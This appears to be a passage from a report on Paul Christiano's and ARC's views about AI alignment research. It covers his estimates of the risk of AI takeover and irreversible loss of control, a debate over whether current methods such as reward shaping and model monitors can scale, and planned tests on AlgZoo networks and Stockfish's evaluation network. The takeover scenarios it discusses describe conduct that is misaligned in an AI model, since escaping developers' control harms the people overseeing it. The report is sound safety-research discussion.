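Christiano uses "break down" to mean that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He doesn't think the other 70–80% of cases are safe, because developers may apply workable methods badly. He separately puts the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and describes these figures as subjective.

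A commenter on his ARC post rejected the premise that existing methods work now, arguing that developers mostly adjust the tasks and rewards in reinforcement learning and that models behave about as one would expect if nobody had tried to align them. As far as the commenter could tell, security incidents were about equally common across models, despite large differences in how much their developers had invested in alignment.

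Christiano answered that he does count adjusting rewards as a method, along with training on documents about good behaviour and using other models as monitors. He gave these a better chance of scaling up than the commenter did. The claim about incident rates is an impression, not a measurement, so it doesn't settle the matter. Both agree that current models are not aligned, but they disagree about whether more of the same methods could fix that.

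Christiano thinks waiting for ordinary methods to fail would be a mistake. Slowing AI down might gain months or years, but people would be busy with emergencies during that time and AI systems might still be poor at conceptual research. He also doubts that people would learn how to replace the methods by seeing them fail. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

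His 10% is well below the 25–50% he gave in 2021 for finding a strategy that looks as if it works, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the newer one has a deadline and refers to a specific plan. That plan requires ARC to find explanations of trained models automatically, extend this to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about behaviour that sampling can't answer.

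Matolcsi believed that his former colleagues usually gave the plan a 10–20% chance. He admitted that his own figure might sound overconfident, and joked that, given the stakes, a higher one would oblige him to return to work at ARC. He wrote before ARC revised the plan, and when Christiano answered his objections in 2026, Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the research to respond in detail. His estimate is therefore better evidence about the 2025 plan than about the present one.

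Christiano says that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months, that is, during 2027. One clear test is whether ARC can find a method that explains several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. Matolcsi said he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by such a method. ARC doesn't yet have one, even for the small networks in its AlgZoo collection.

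One commenter claimed to have explained the 432-weight network in that collection, using a tool he has kept private. He reported that his calculated accuracy of 0.953019 matched the sampled accuracy to the last digit. Sampling has random error, so an exact match suggests that both numbers came from the same samples, in which case his figure would not be a mechanistic estimate.

A harder test is the small network that the chess program Stockfish uses to judge positions. ARC would first need to estimate how often White wins from a given position under random play, more accurately than by playing out random games. It would then have to explain why the network's judgements match the results. Christiano thinks this would be perhaps halfway to explaining a language model.
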